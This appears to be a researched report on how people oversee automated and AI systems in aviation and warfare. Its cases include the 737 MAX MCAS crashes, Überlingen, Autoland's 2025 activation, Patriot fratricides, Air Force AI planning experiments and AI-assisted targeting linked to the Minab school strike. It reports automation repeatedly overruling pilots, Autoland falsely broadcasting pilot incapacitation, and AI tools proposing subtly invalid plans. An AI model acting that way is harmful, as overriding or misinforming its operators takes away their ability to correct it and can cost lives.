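Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Its task was as narrow as that of Auto GCAS, but it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and nothing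 limited how often it could activate.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610, and MCAS began pushing the nose down shortly after take-off from Jakarta. The captain raised the nose with the trim switches on his control wheel, but MCAS reactivated five seconds after he released them. He countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

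Two cut-out switches between the pilots would have stopped MCAS. But Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had no reason to know it existed. The evening before, another crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault had used the switches and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation as a familiar stabiliser fault and respond within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor failure that caused the movement. On the real flight, the bad sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so Boeing had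 in effect based its time estimate on a fault that was much easier to diagnose.

Knowing about MCAS was not enough to save the second aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to a false activation. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim. They then had to move the stabiliser by hand, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to do so, partly because the engines were still at take-off power. The crew turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

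Boeing's redesign corrected each of these weaknesses. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high-nose event, and it cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column.

The assumption about pilots is harder to correct because it applies to many other systems. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that regulators responded to the accidents by asking two industry standards committees to address the assumption. Manufacturers test crew reactions with their own methods, but the industry has no agreed way to check a safety analysis's assumptions about those reactions.

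### Überlingen and the rule that followed

A machine can also overrule a crew without operating the controls, if a rule requires the crew to obey it. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with other aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. The air traffic controller, who was handling two workstations alone, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later their TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but they kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction and also descended. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

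Either source of instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision. The aircraft would have separated if the Tupolev had climbed, or if it had descended while the Boeing stayed level. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller did not know which instructions TCAS had given either crew.

The crews' manuals were not entirely clear about which instruction took priority, even though two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other 17 months earlier after a similar conflict between instructions. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the risk of collision has passed.

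TCAS deserves priority here because it coordinates both aircraft and updates about once a second, whereas a controller relies on radar that updates more slowly and has to speak to each crew in turn. The exception is also sensible, since TCAS may not detect other dangers, such as a mountain.

### The first emergency landing by Autoland

Garmin's Autoland takes over for much longer than the other systems. It selects an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It was available on more than 2,000 aircraft by June 2026, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). Most of the demand is for single-pilot aircraft, where passengers would otherwise have nobody to land the plane if the pilot collapsed.

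Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. The system falsely announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. Garmin confirmed the landing, and King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the company as calling it the first complete use of Autoland in an actual emergency.

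The operator said the pilots left Autoland on because they were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They could cancel Autoland, but could not keep some of its functions on and turn others off. They monitored it and were ready to take over. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes how the system checks for a pilot response before Autoland engages after an emergency descent. In its statement, the operator did not explain whether the crew missed this check or chose not to respond.

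Garmin designed Autoland for when nobody in the cockpit can fly the aircraft. The Air Current reports that this let the company certify it to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland's use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

The lower standard is reasonable for the system's intended purpose. Suppose an automatic landing fails once in 100 attempts. That is much safer for passengers whose pilot is unconscious, but a healthy crew that would land safely 999 times in 1,000 would make a crash ten times as likely by handing over control. The King Air's crew were in more danger than usual, so they may have been right to leave the system on. But Garmin has not disclosed which reliability requirements the regulators relaxed, so the pilots could hardly have made this comparison.

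Conscious pilots also had little information or control. They could not change radio frequency without cancelling Autoland, and the manual did not mention that the system cannot abandon a landing and try again. According to the FAA's overview, Autoland does not check for other aircraft or runway closures, or follow a controller's instructions. At the airport near Denver, the tower controller made up for this by clearing the King Air to land on any runway and keeping other aircraft away. The FAA is investigating the event, and Garmin is reconsidering some of its assumptions.

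### When an override works

The table compares the four systems, with MCAS as it was before the redesign.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS | TCAS | Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Avoid the ground | Push a high nose down | Avoid another aircraft | Fly to an airport and land |
| Time for a person to act | A second or two | No emergency until MCAS misfired | Usually under a minute | Minutes, but perhaps nobody able to act |
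| Source of data | Navigation data and a terrain map | One sensor | Signals exchanged between aircraft | Satellite navigation, terrain and weather data |
| Effect of a false activation | A brief pull-up | Repeated pushes towards the ground | A short climb or descent | An unplanned landing |
| Way to stop it | Pilot override | Switches, but a system unknown to the first crew | The crew can decline to follow it | The pilot can cancel it |

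MCAS had a narrow task, but that was not enough. Its designers also needed to make false activations rare, by comparing sensors, and easy to survive. The threshold rule described earlier lets a machine act on weaker evidence when acting needlessly does little harm. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up, which is usually harmless when done by mistake. MCAS pushed the nose down, which just after take-off may leave no height for recovery. It therefore needed stronger evidence than Auto GCAS, but it acted on a reading from one sensor.

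If a system compares its sensors and turns itself off when they disagree, the crew loses its protection. On Air France 447, inconsistent speed readings disabled the stall protection just as the pilots took over. It is acceptable for MCAS to turn off, since pilots can fly the 737 MAX safely without it, but a system that the crew depends on needs enough sensors to keep working after one fails.

Autoland does not fit the pattern well, because its task is broad and takes many minutes. It is justified by the absence of a capable pilot, and that justification weakens when one is present. The case for overruling a healthy crew is stronger for the other systems, because they act when even a good pilot may be too slow or badly informed.

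### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

If automation can land an aircraft whose pilots have collapsed, an airline might ask why it needs two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied two proposals. Under the first, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Under the second, which would come later, an airliner would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

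Supporters in the industry expect new technology to improve safety and efficiency, with better cockpits and help from the ground making up for the missing pilot. The saving is clearest on long flights, which now carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls. Two pilots taking turns alone at the controls could replace them.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects that the first proposal would extend the limits on flying time by leaving one pilot alone at the controls for long periods. It sees the proposal as a step towards removing the second pilot altogether, at a time when growing air traffic requires safety to improve. Both sides have money or jobs at stake, so EASA's study is more useful than either side's claims.

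In a study published in June 2025, EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. Its main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks, physical needs such as going to the toilet, and the difficulty of detecting that a pilot is incapacitated. FLYER reports that the pilots' association thought the study had stalled the idea for now. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) predicted that Airbus would continue its research.

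To meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, whatever replaced the second pilot would have to work in all but about one of every 1,100 cases in which the remaining pilot was incapacitated. This estimate assumes that a pilot has a 1% chance per year of sudden incapacitation, a limit that aviation doctors often use, and that the aircraft would crash without a backup. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, a 1% chance is about one incapacitation in 876,000 hours. A sleeping colleague could be the backup, but only if something reliably detected the incapacitation and the colleague woke up fit to fly.

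Incapacitation may be the easier problem, because designers know what the backup has to do. Pilots also deal with faults that nobody foresaw. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases there was no checklist or procedure to follow. The analysis covers only successes and doesn't show how many needed two pilots. But it suggests that automation able to handle every emergency that has a checklist or procedure would still leave important work for the crew.

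EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. This sequence is sensible because a second pilot can catch the technology's early mistakes. However, these flights will provide more evidence about how well the technology works than about how a tired pilot behaves when alone with it.

### EASA's levels of human-AI teaming

EASA also classifies AI systems by how authority is divided between the machine and its user. The table follows EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which set initial objectives for Levels 1 and 2 as a basis for later rules. EASA has since added a Level 0 for AI that processes information without any direct link to a user or a decision.

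| Level | Division of authority | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | AI supplies information, and the person decides and acts | Information the user can understand |
| 1B: assistance | AI also helps the person choose, but the person acts | Explanations suited to the decision and the time available |
| 2A: cooperation | AI carries out tasks allocated in advance | Feedback on its actions, and full oversight and override by the user |
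| 2B: collaboration | Person and AI reallocate tasks as they work | The same, plus communication and a shared picture of the situation |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | AI decides and acts while a person monitors remotely | New thinking about who is accountable |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | AI decides and acts without a person | The same, with no user to step in |

In EASA's example of collaboration, an AI system manages the aircraft's speed during a descent while the pilot manages its attitude, and they can exchange tasks if conditions change. Under cooperation, the designers would have fixed the possible divisions of work in advance. Collaboration is more flexible, but it adds the risk that the pilot and the AI will each leave a task to the other.

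Level 3 is the least settled. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed guidance that covers it for the first time, and took comments until August. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a separate proposal for detailed specifications, from November 2025, covers only Levels 1 and 2. Under the 2024 paper, EASA will not initially accept machine learning in components that need either of the two highest levels of software assurance, so a neural network could not yet be used where its failure might directly cause a crash.

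At Level 2, the user must be able to override the AI at any time. This does little to help a user who has no time to recognise the problem or does not know how to respond. The Lion Air crew, for example, had working cut-out switches throughout their flight. A paper EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific regulators suggests a better test, which is whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". Boeing's four-second assumption would have failed that test if the company had tried it on pilots who had never heard of MCAS, with all the alarms sounding.

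## Can people check military plans as fast as machines propose them?

People can keep up with a planning machine if they approve only a few of its proposals or do most of the checking beforehand, but not if they have to examine everything it produces. Air-defence crews faced a simpler version of this problem long before software could write plans, because their machines identified only one target at a time. Even so, in 2003 the machines wrongly identified two allied aircraft as targets.

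### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly.

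In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The table draws on the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

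| What the crew could check | Why it did not save the Tornado |
|---|---|
| Whether the object answered an electronic identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second method |
| What other units could see | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
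| Whether the object changed course | The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |
| Whether it flew like an Iraqi missile | The computer's criteria covered missiles from all over the world, and so did the crew's training |

The crew's identification check was also partly a repeat of the computer's own test, because a missing reply was one of the criteria the computer used to recognise a missile. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, it could have killed the crew while they waited.

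Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. According to Hawley, radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no real target to intercept, the missile hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

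The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Those shootdowns were two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18%, a rate that Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes as unacceptable.

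The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also recommended improving electronic identification, which had performed poorly in many exercises, and the sharing of information between air-defence systems. The Tornado case suggests that better identification and information sharing matter at least as much as operator control. A Patriot crew decided whether to fire, but it had almost no information except the system's own data.

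Hawley is less hopeful about operators. Like Bainbridge, he thinks people supervise automation poorly, and he argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. In an earlier report, he wrote that tests had revealed Patriot's classification errors before the war, but that operators did not learn about them in training. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications. By 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script.

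After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission before every shot. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

### Thousands of plans in an hour

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test software that proposes whole plans. In the second, in summer 2025, seven teams had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

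Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He cautioned that not all of the software's plans would work. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

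Both accounts could be true, because software can be as accurate as people and still make many mistakes if people do too. Even the official account mentions a case in which only 70% of recommendations were valid. It adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%, so a single flaw caused at least two-thirds of the errors. A reviewer who recognised such a flaw could reject hundreds of plans at once, but one who missed it might be reassured that the plans agreed with each other.

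One person would need almost 17 hours to read all 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each, and ten seconds is barely long enough to notice a problem with the weather. But nobody needs 300 solutions to one problem. The next table shows a case where a useful check takes two minutes and 70% of the plans are valid.

| What one reviewer does for 20 problems | Plans checked | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every plan | 6,000 | 200 hours |
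| Checks three plans per problem | 60 | 2 hours |
| Checks plans until one is valid for each problem | About 29 | About 57 minutes |

At the pace the general described, staff would need about 1 hour 47 minutes to write one plan for each problem. The software wrote plans about 400 times as fast as people, but in this example it only roughly halves the time needed to get a checked plan. If checking a plan took five minutes instead of two, the software would save no time. Tools that speed up checking may therefore be more useful than tools that produce more plans.

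### The best machine against stressed people

In the third experiment, in September 2025, operators from the US, Canada and the UK took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of them viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software scored 97% and that the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute. A course of action here is a sequence of steps with its supporting forces, such as a bomber's route and the refuelling and jamming it needs.

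The comparison was between the best of several tools and people in general. Picking the best score afterwards exaggerates how good that tool is, particularly if each tool produced few plans. If six tools each produced 20 plans and every tool's true success rate was 85%, there would be a 69% chance that at least one scored 95% or higher by luck. Luck of this kind cannot explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but an air force choosing software would need to know how the same tool did on new problems. Henley does not give the other tools' scores or the number of plans.

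Conditions also favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations but also had to plan across land, sea, space and cyberspace. One was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents. People forgot parts of them, while the company behind the best tool had converted all the material into a form its software could use.

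Stress and unfamiliar problems are realistic in war, so including them in the experiment was fair, but they make 48% a poor estimate of how well experienced planners perform at their usual work. Wartime information about an enemy is also unlikely to be as tidy as information that a company has had time to prepare.

Weather is a more serious omission. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The general had used weather as the example of what the earlier tools overlooked. The 97% score is therefore weak evidence that the developers had fixed that problem.

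The Air Force, which runs the programme, also judged which plans were viable. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. They also don't report whether anyone tested the plans against a simulated enemy, which could reveal plans that look sound to an expert but fail when the opponent does something unexpected.

Even so, better plans would greatly reduce the burden on reviewers. If 70% of plans are valid and a reviewer catches 80% of the flawed ones while approving all the good ones, about 8% of the approved plans are flawed. With 97% valid, the figure falls to 0.6%. The reviewer might well become complacent and catch only 20% of the flawed plans, but then only 2.4% of approved plans would be flawed. Those few plans may still include the ones that would kill the wrong people.

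### Linking the tools together

Producing a course of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. In May 2026, an experiment called MASH linked three steps, using software from different companies. The first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third added supporting forces. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the software, the team completed five or six tasks in that time.

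The captain's team had also had a week to practise, so the software may not account for all of its success. The operators were also evaluating the software, looking for flaws while the developers sat behind them and made changes. This is a good way to improve software, but operators in a war would have less time to look for flaws and no developer there to fix them.

Linking tools can also multiply errors. If each of the three steps is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 91% of the time. At 90% per step, the figure falls to 73%. A reviewer who sees only the finished plan may not realise that it rests on a poor choice in the first step.

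In July 2026 the Air Force was still analysing the results and described only "initial trends" towards faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026) reports that a later experiment collected data on workload, but it gives no figures for speed or accuracy. It is still unclear how often people using the software approve a bad plan.

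### Maven in the Iran war

The United States was already using AI to help plan real strikes. In the war that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), an analysis by a US Air Force officer. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude provided what the analysis calls an additional reasoning layer. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also generated courses of action and identified which unit was best placed to strike.

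A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people were working at once and may have prepared some targets long before. With 50 analysts on duty at all times, each target could have had 72 minutes of one analyst's time, and with five, about seven minutes. The number of reviewers is not public, so the pace alone cannot show whether people checked the targets properly.

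Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said AI had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators that people needed 20 to 30 minutes to send an aircrew top-secret intelligence about threats. Software could convert the intelligence to a lower classification and deliver it in two or three seconds, with people on the loop, according to Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*.

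Conley said that data showed the tool had saved many aircraft in 60 days, but gave no number. The claim is plausible, since an aircraft flying at 300 kilometres per hour covers 100 kilometres in 20 minutes and could enter a missile's range before a warning arrived.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 120 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in total, while Iranian state media reported 182.

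In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after November's midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. It had still not published the report on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so the account below comes from journalists and mostly unnamed officials.

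Most accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on the same block as buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy and had once been part of the navy's base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. The target data evidently did not reflect this change, which was at least nine years old.

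The accounts differ over whether reviewers had reason to suspect this. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people with the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". The Decoder describes a missed note that identified the site as a school. Some officials may have dismissed the warnings while the analysts who reviewed the target never saw them.

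AI's role is also disputed. Semafor's sources blame people. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the Pentagon review, reported that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts (cited in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). These explanations can both be true, because relying too heavily on software is a human error.

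Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). AI could have contributed to the strike even if a human made the final decision, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado.

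Better image recognition alone would probably not have prevented the strike at Minab, because the database had the building's location right but its use wrong. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are too old to describe the current system, and they don't measure the ability to catch an error in a building's listed use.

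CNN's sources said the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation, according to Egypt Independent. If those reports are right, someone could have corrected the record at any point in those years, and the time available on the day of the strike was not the main limit. Even during a fast campaign, staff could concentrate on the targets whose data was most likely to be out of date. If 200 of 1,000 targets had old data and each needed half an hour of fresh checking, 50 analysts could finish in two hours. Software could help by comparing targets with public maps and sending mismatches to a person, as some targeting experts have proposed, according to The Decoder.

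### When speed protects people

People would also die if every military decision had to wait for a person to check it. If 20 missiles arrive within two minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, the operator can check only four. Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high degree of automation, and warns that a defence can also fail because operators trust the machine too little.

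The threshold rule described earlier helps distinguish this case from the Patriot shootdowns. Firing at a false missile wastes an interceptor in empty airspace but can kill a crew in airspace full of friendly aircraft, so the operator needs stronger evidence there. Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to this difference because it had few points at which operators could influence a decision without switching the mode off.

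Conley's warning system can act on weak evidence because a false warning usually causes only a detour, although an error in declassifying intelligence could expose its source. Strikes on enemy missile launchers can also be urgent, since a launcher may move or fire within minutes. Striking quickly gives much less protection when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. An attacker may want to surprise the enemy by striking many such buildings at once, but can verify them beforehand.

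### Pilots with drone wingmen

The Air Force is developing semi-autonomous drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. The fighter pilot would have to supervise the drones while flying. If four drones each needed a decision from the pilot every two minutes, and each decision took 15 seconds, the decisions would take up half of the pilot's time. Requiring fewer decisions from the pilot would leave more time for flying, but the drones would have to make more decisions on their own.

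*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests agreeing in advance who decides what. The pilot would set the mission's aims and be able to override the machines, which could act alone only within preset limits and in emergencies that leave the pilot no time to reply. The cockpit would clearly distinguish advice, requests for consent and emergency action. In combat, a recommendation with a short reason, a confidence level and the next intended action may be more useful than a full explanation. Researchers have yet to test these proposals, but the F-18 shootdown supports making modes distinct, because the officer who ordered the launchers to ready either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode.

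*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, expects pilots to develop trust in the drones through simulations and exercises. Some pilots may start with very little trust. The War Zone describes an earlier test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would put him in danger. Exercises in which the drones sometimes fail would teach pilots more about when to trust them than demonstrations in which everything works.

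### What US rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve some weapons that choose their own targets, both before development and before use. The directive exempts from this requirement certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle.

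That exemption reflects the protective value of speed, but the word "appropriate" is vague. Hawley says that nobody clearly defined an earlier requirement for "positive human control", and that officials would accept little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The newer wording could be interpreted just as loosely unless commanders specify what a person must be able to see, how much time they need and what they can stop.

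The directive also concerns weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets for people to approve. A strike can therefore comply with the directive even if the person approving the target has only the machine's data and a few seconds to review it. Other rules still apply, including the duty under the laws of war to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. The unpublished investigation should be able to show whether the people who approved the Minab strike took those precautions.

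## Which designs, procedures and training help?

The strongest evidence from trained users is for automatic safety limits, which have saved the lives of fighter pilots. Asking operators to approve a machine's decisions and letting trainees practise with failures have both helped novices in experiments. There is much less evidence for other common recommendations, such as having people decide before they see the machine's answer.

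### Screens that people can follow

A machine is easier to supervise if people can see what it is doing (observability), tell what it will do next (predictability) and change what it does (directability). *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) treated observability and directability as the two basic requirements. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) added that people and machines must be able to predict each other. Matthew Johnson and colleagues later built a design method, coactive design, around all three properties.

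The prototype screen for STARS, the US military satellite programme described earlier, shows what they mean in practice.

| Part of the screen | What the operator can do with it | Main property |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | See when and why the safety monitor intervened | Observability |
| Planned paths | Compare the paths that different controllers would fly | Predictability |
| List of safety limits | Change a limit's value or priority, or turn it off | Directability |
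| Choice of neural network | Select one that saves fuel or one that works more aggressively | Directability |

Suppose a satellite stops short of the object it is inspecting. The operator might suspect a thruster fault, but the timeline would show that the monitor had stopped the satellite to keep a minimum distance. If that distance was too cautious, the operator could reduce it and continue the mission.

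The operator still has little control over individual manoeuvres once a network is flying the satellite. The designers hoped to let operators change the network's priorities during a mission, but the method was not mature enough. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues did not test the screen with operators, leaving that to future work, so the screen illustrates the three properties but does not show that they improve performance.

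Adding information to a screen also gives people more to read. On 4 November 2010 an engine broke apart on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. The crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts, many of which called for actions they had already taken, according to *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017). During this time a fuel leak was putting the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set the alerts aside, worked out which systems still functioned, and landed safely. A summary of the working systems would probably have helped them more than further alerts.

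A machine can also reveal too little. For example, it may compensate for a growing fault and so hide it. Klein, Woods and colleagues want machines to signal such difficulty early, but warn that alarms with fixed thresholds usually sound too early or too late. A gauge showing how much correction an autopilot is applying would need no threshold, but the crew would have to remember to look at it.

### Plans, reasons and uncertainty

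Transparency means showing people a machine's plan, the reasons for it and how uncertain the machine is. It is supposed to help them accept good advice and reject bad advice. In the path-planner experiment described earlier, people complied twice as often when they could see the reason for a new route. To find out whether transparency also improves decisions, experimenters need to include bad advice and count how often people reject it.

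Extra information does not always increase workload. The vibrating vest described earlier improved people's reported awareness of hazards without adding to their reported workload. But the vest conveyed a direction, which is much quicker to take in than a written explanation, so the result may not apply to explanations.

Showing uncertainty could save time by directing people to the cases most worth checking. Suppose software labels 100 objects and gets eight wrong, and the operator has time to check 20. If six of the errors are among the 20 labels with the lowest confidence, the operator can correct those six. If the software's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, checking 20 labels will typically find only one or two errors. In the quiz tournament described earlier, the AI teammates' confidence was hardly better than chance at showing who was right in a disagreement. Designers should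 therefore compare a machine's stated confidence with its results before displaying that confidence to operators.

In an emergency, the plan is probably the most useful of the three, because an operator can see almost at once that a planned path crosses a keep-out zone. A reason takes longer to check.

### Dividing the work

Designers can fix the division of work between a person and a machine in advance, let the person adjust it during the task, or let the machine adapt it. The main purpose is to keep the person's workload manageable while leaving them involved enough to catch mistakes.

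*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared four fixed divisions of work between person and drones. Each of the 41 participants completed one five-minute mission under each division, supervising four simulated drones that searched for soldiers. They then had to choose a route without enemies for a convoy. The drones missed two targets in every mission. They also mislabelled two others, except in the manual condition, where they did not label targets.

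| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Advice barely changed accuracy or workload, because participants still had to classify every target themselves. Consent and veto both improved accuracy and reduced workload. But participants left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected under veto, which did not require them to look at the labels. The differences in route choice were too small to support a firm conclusion.

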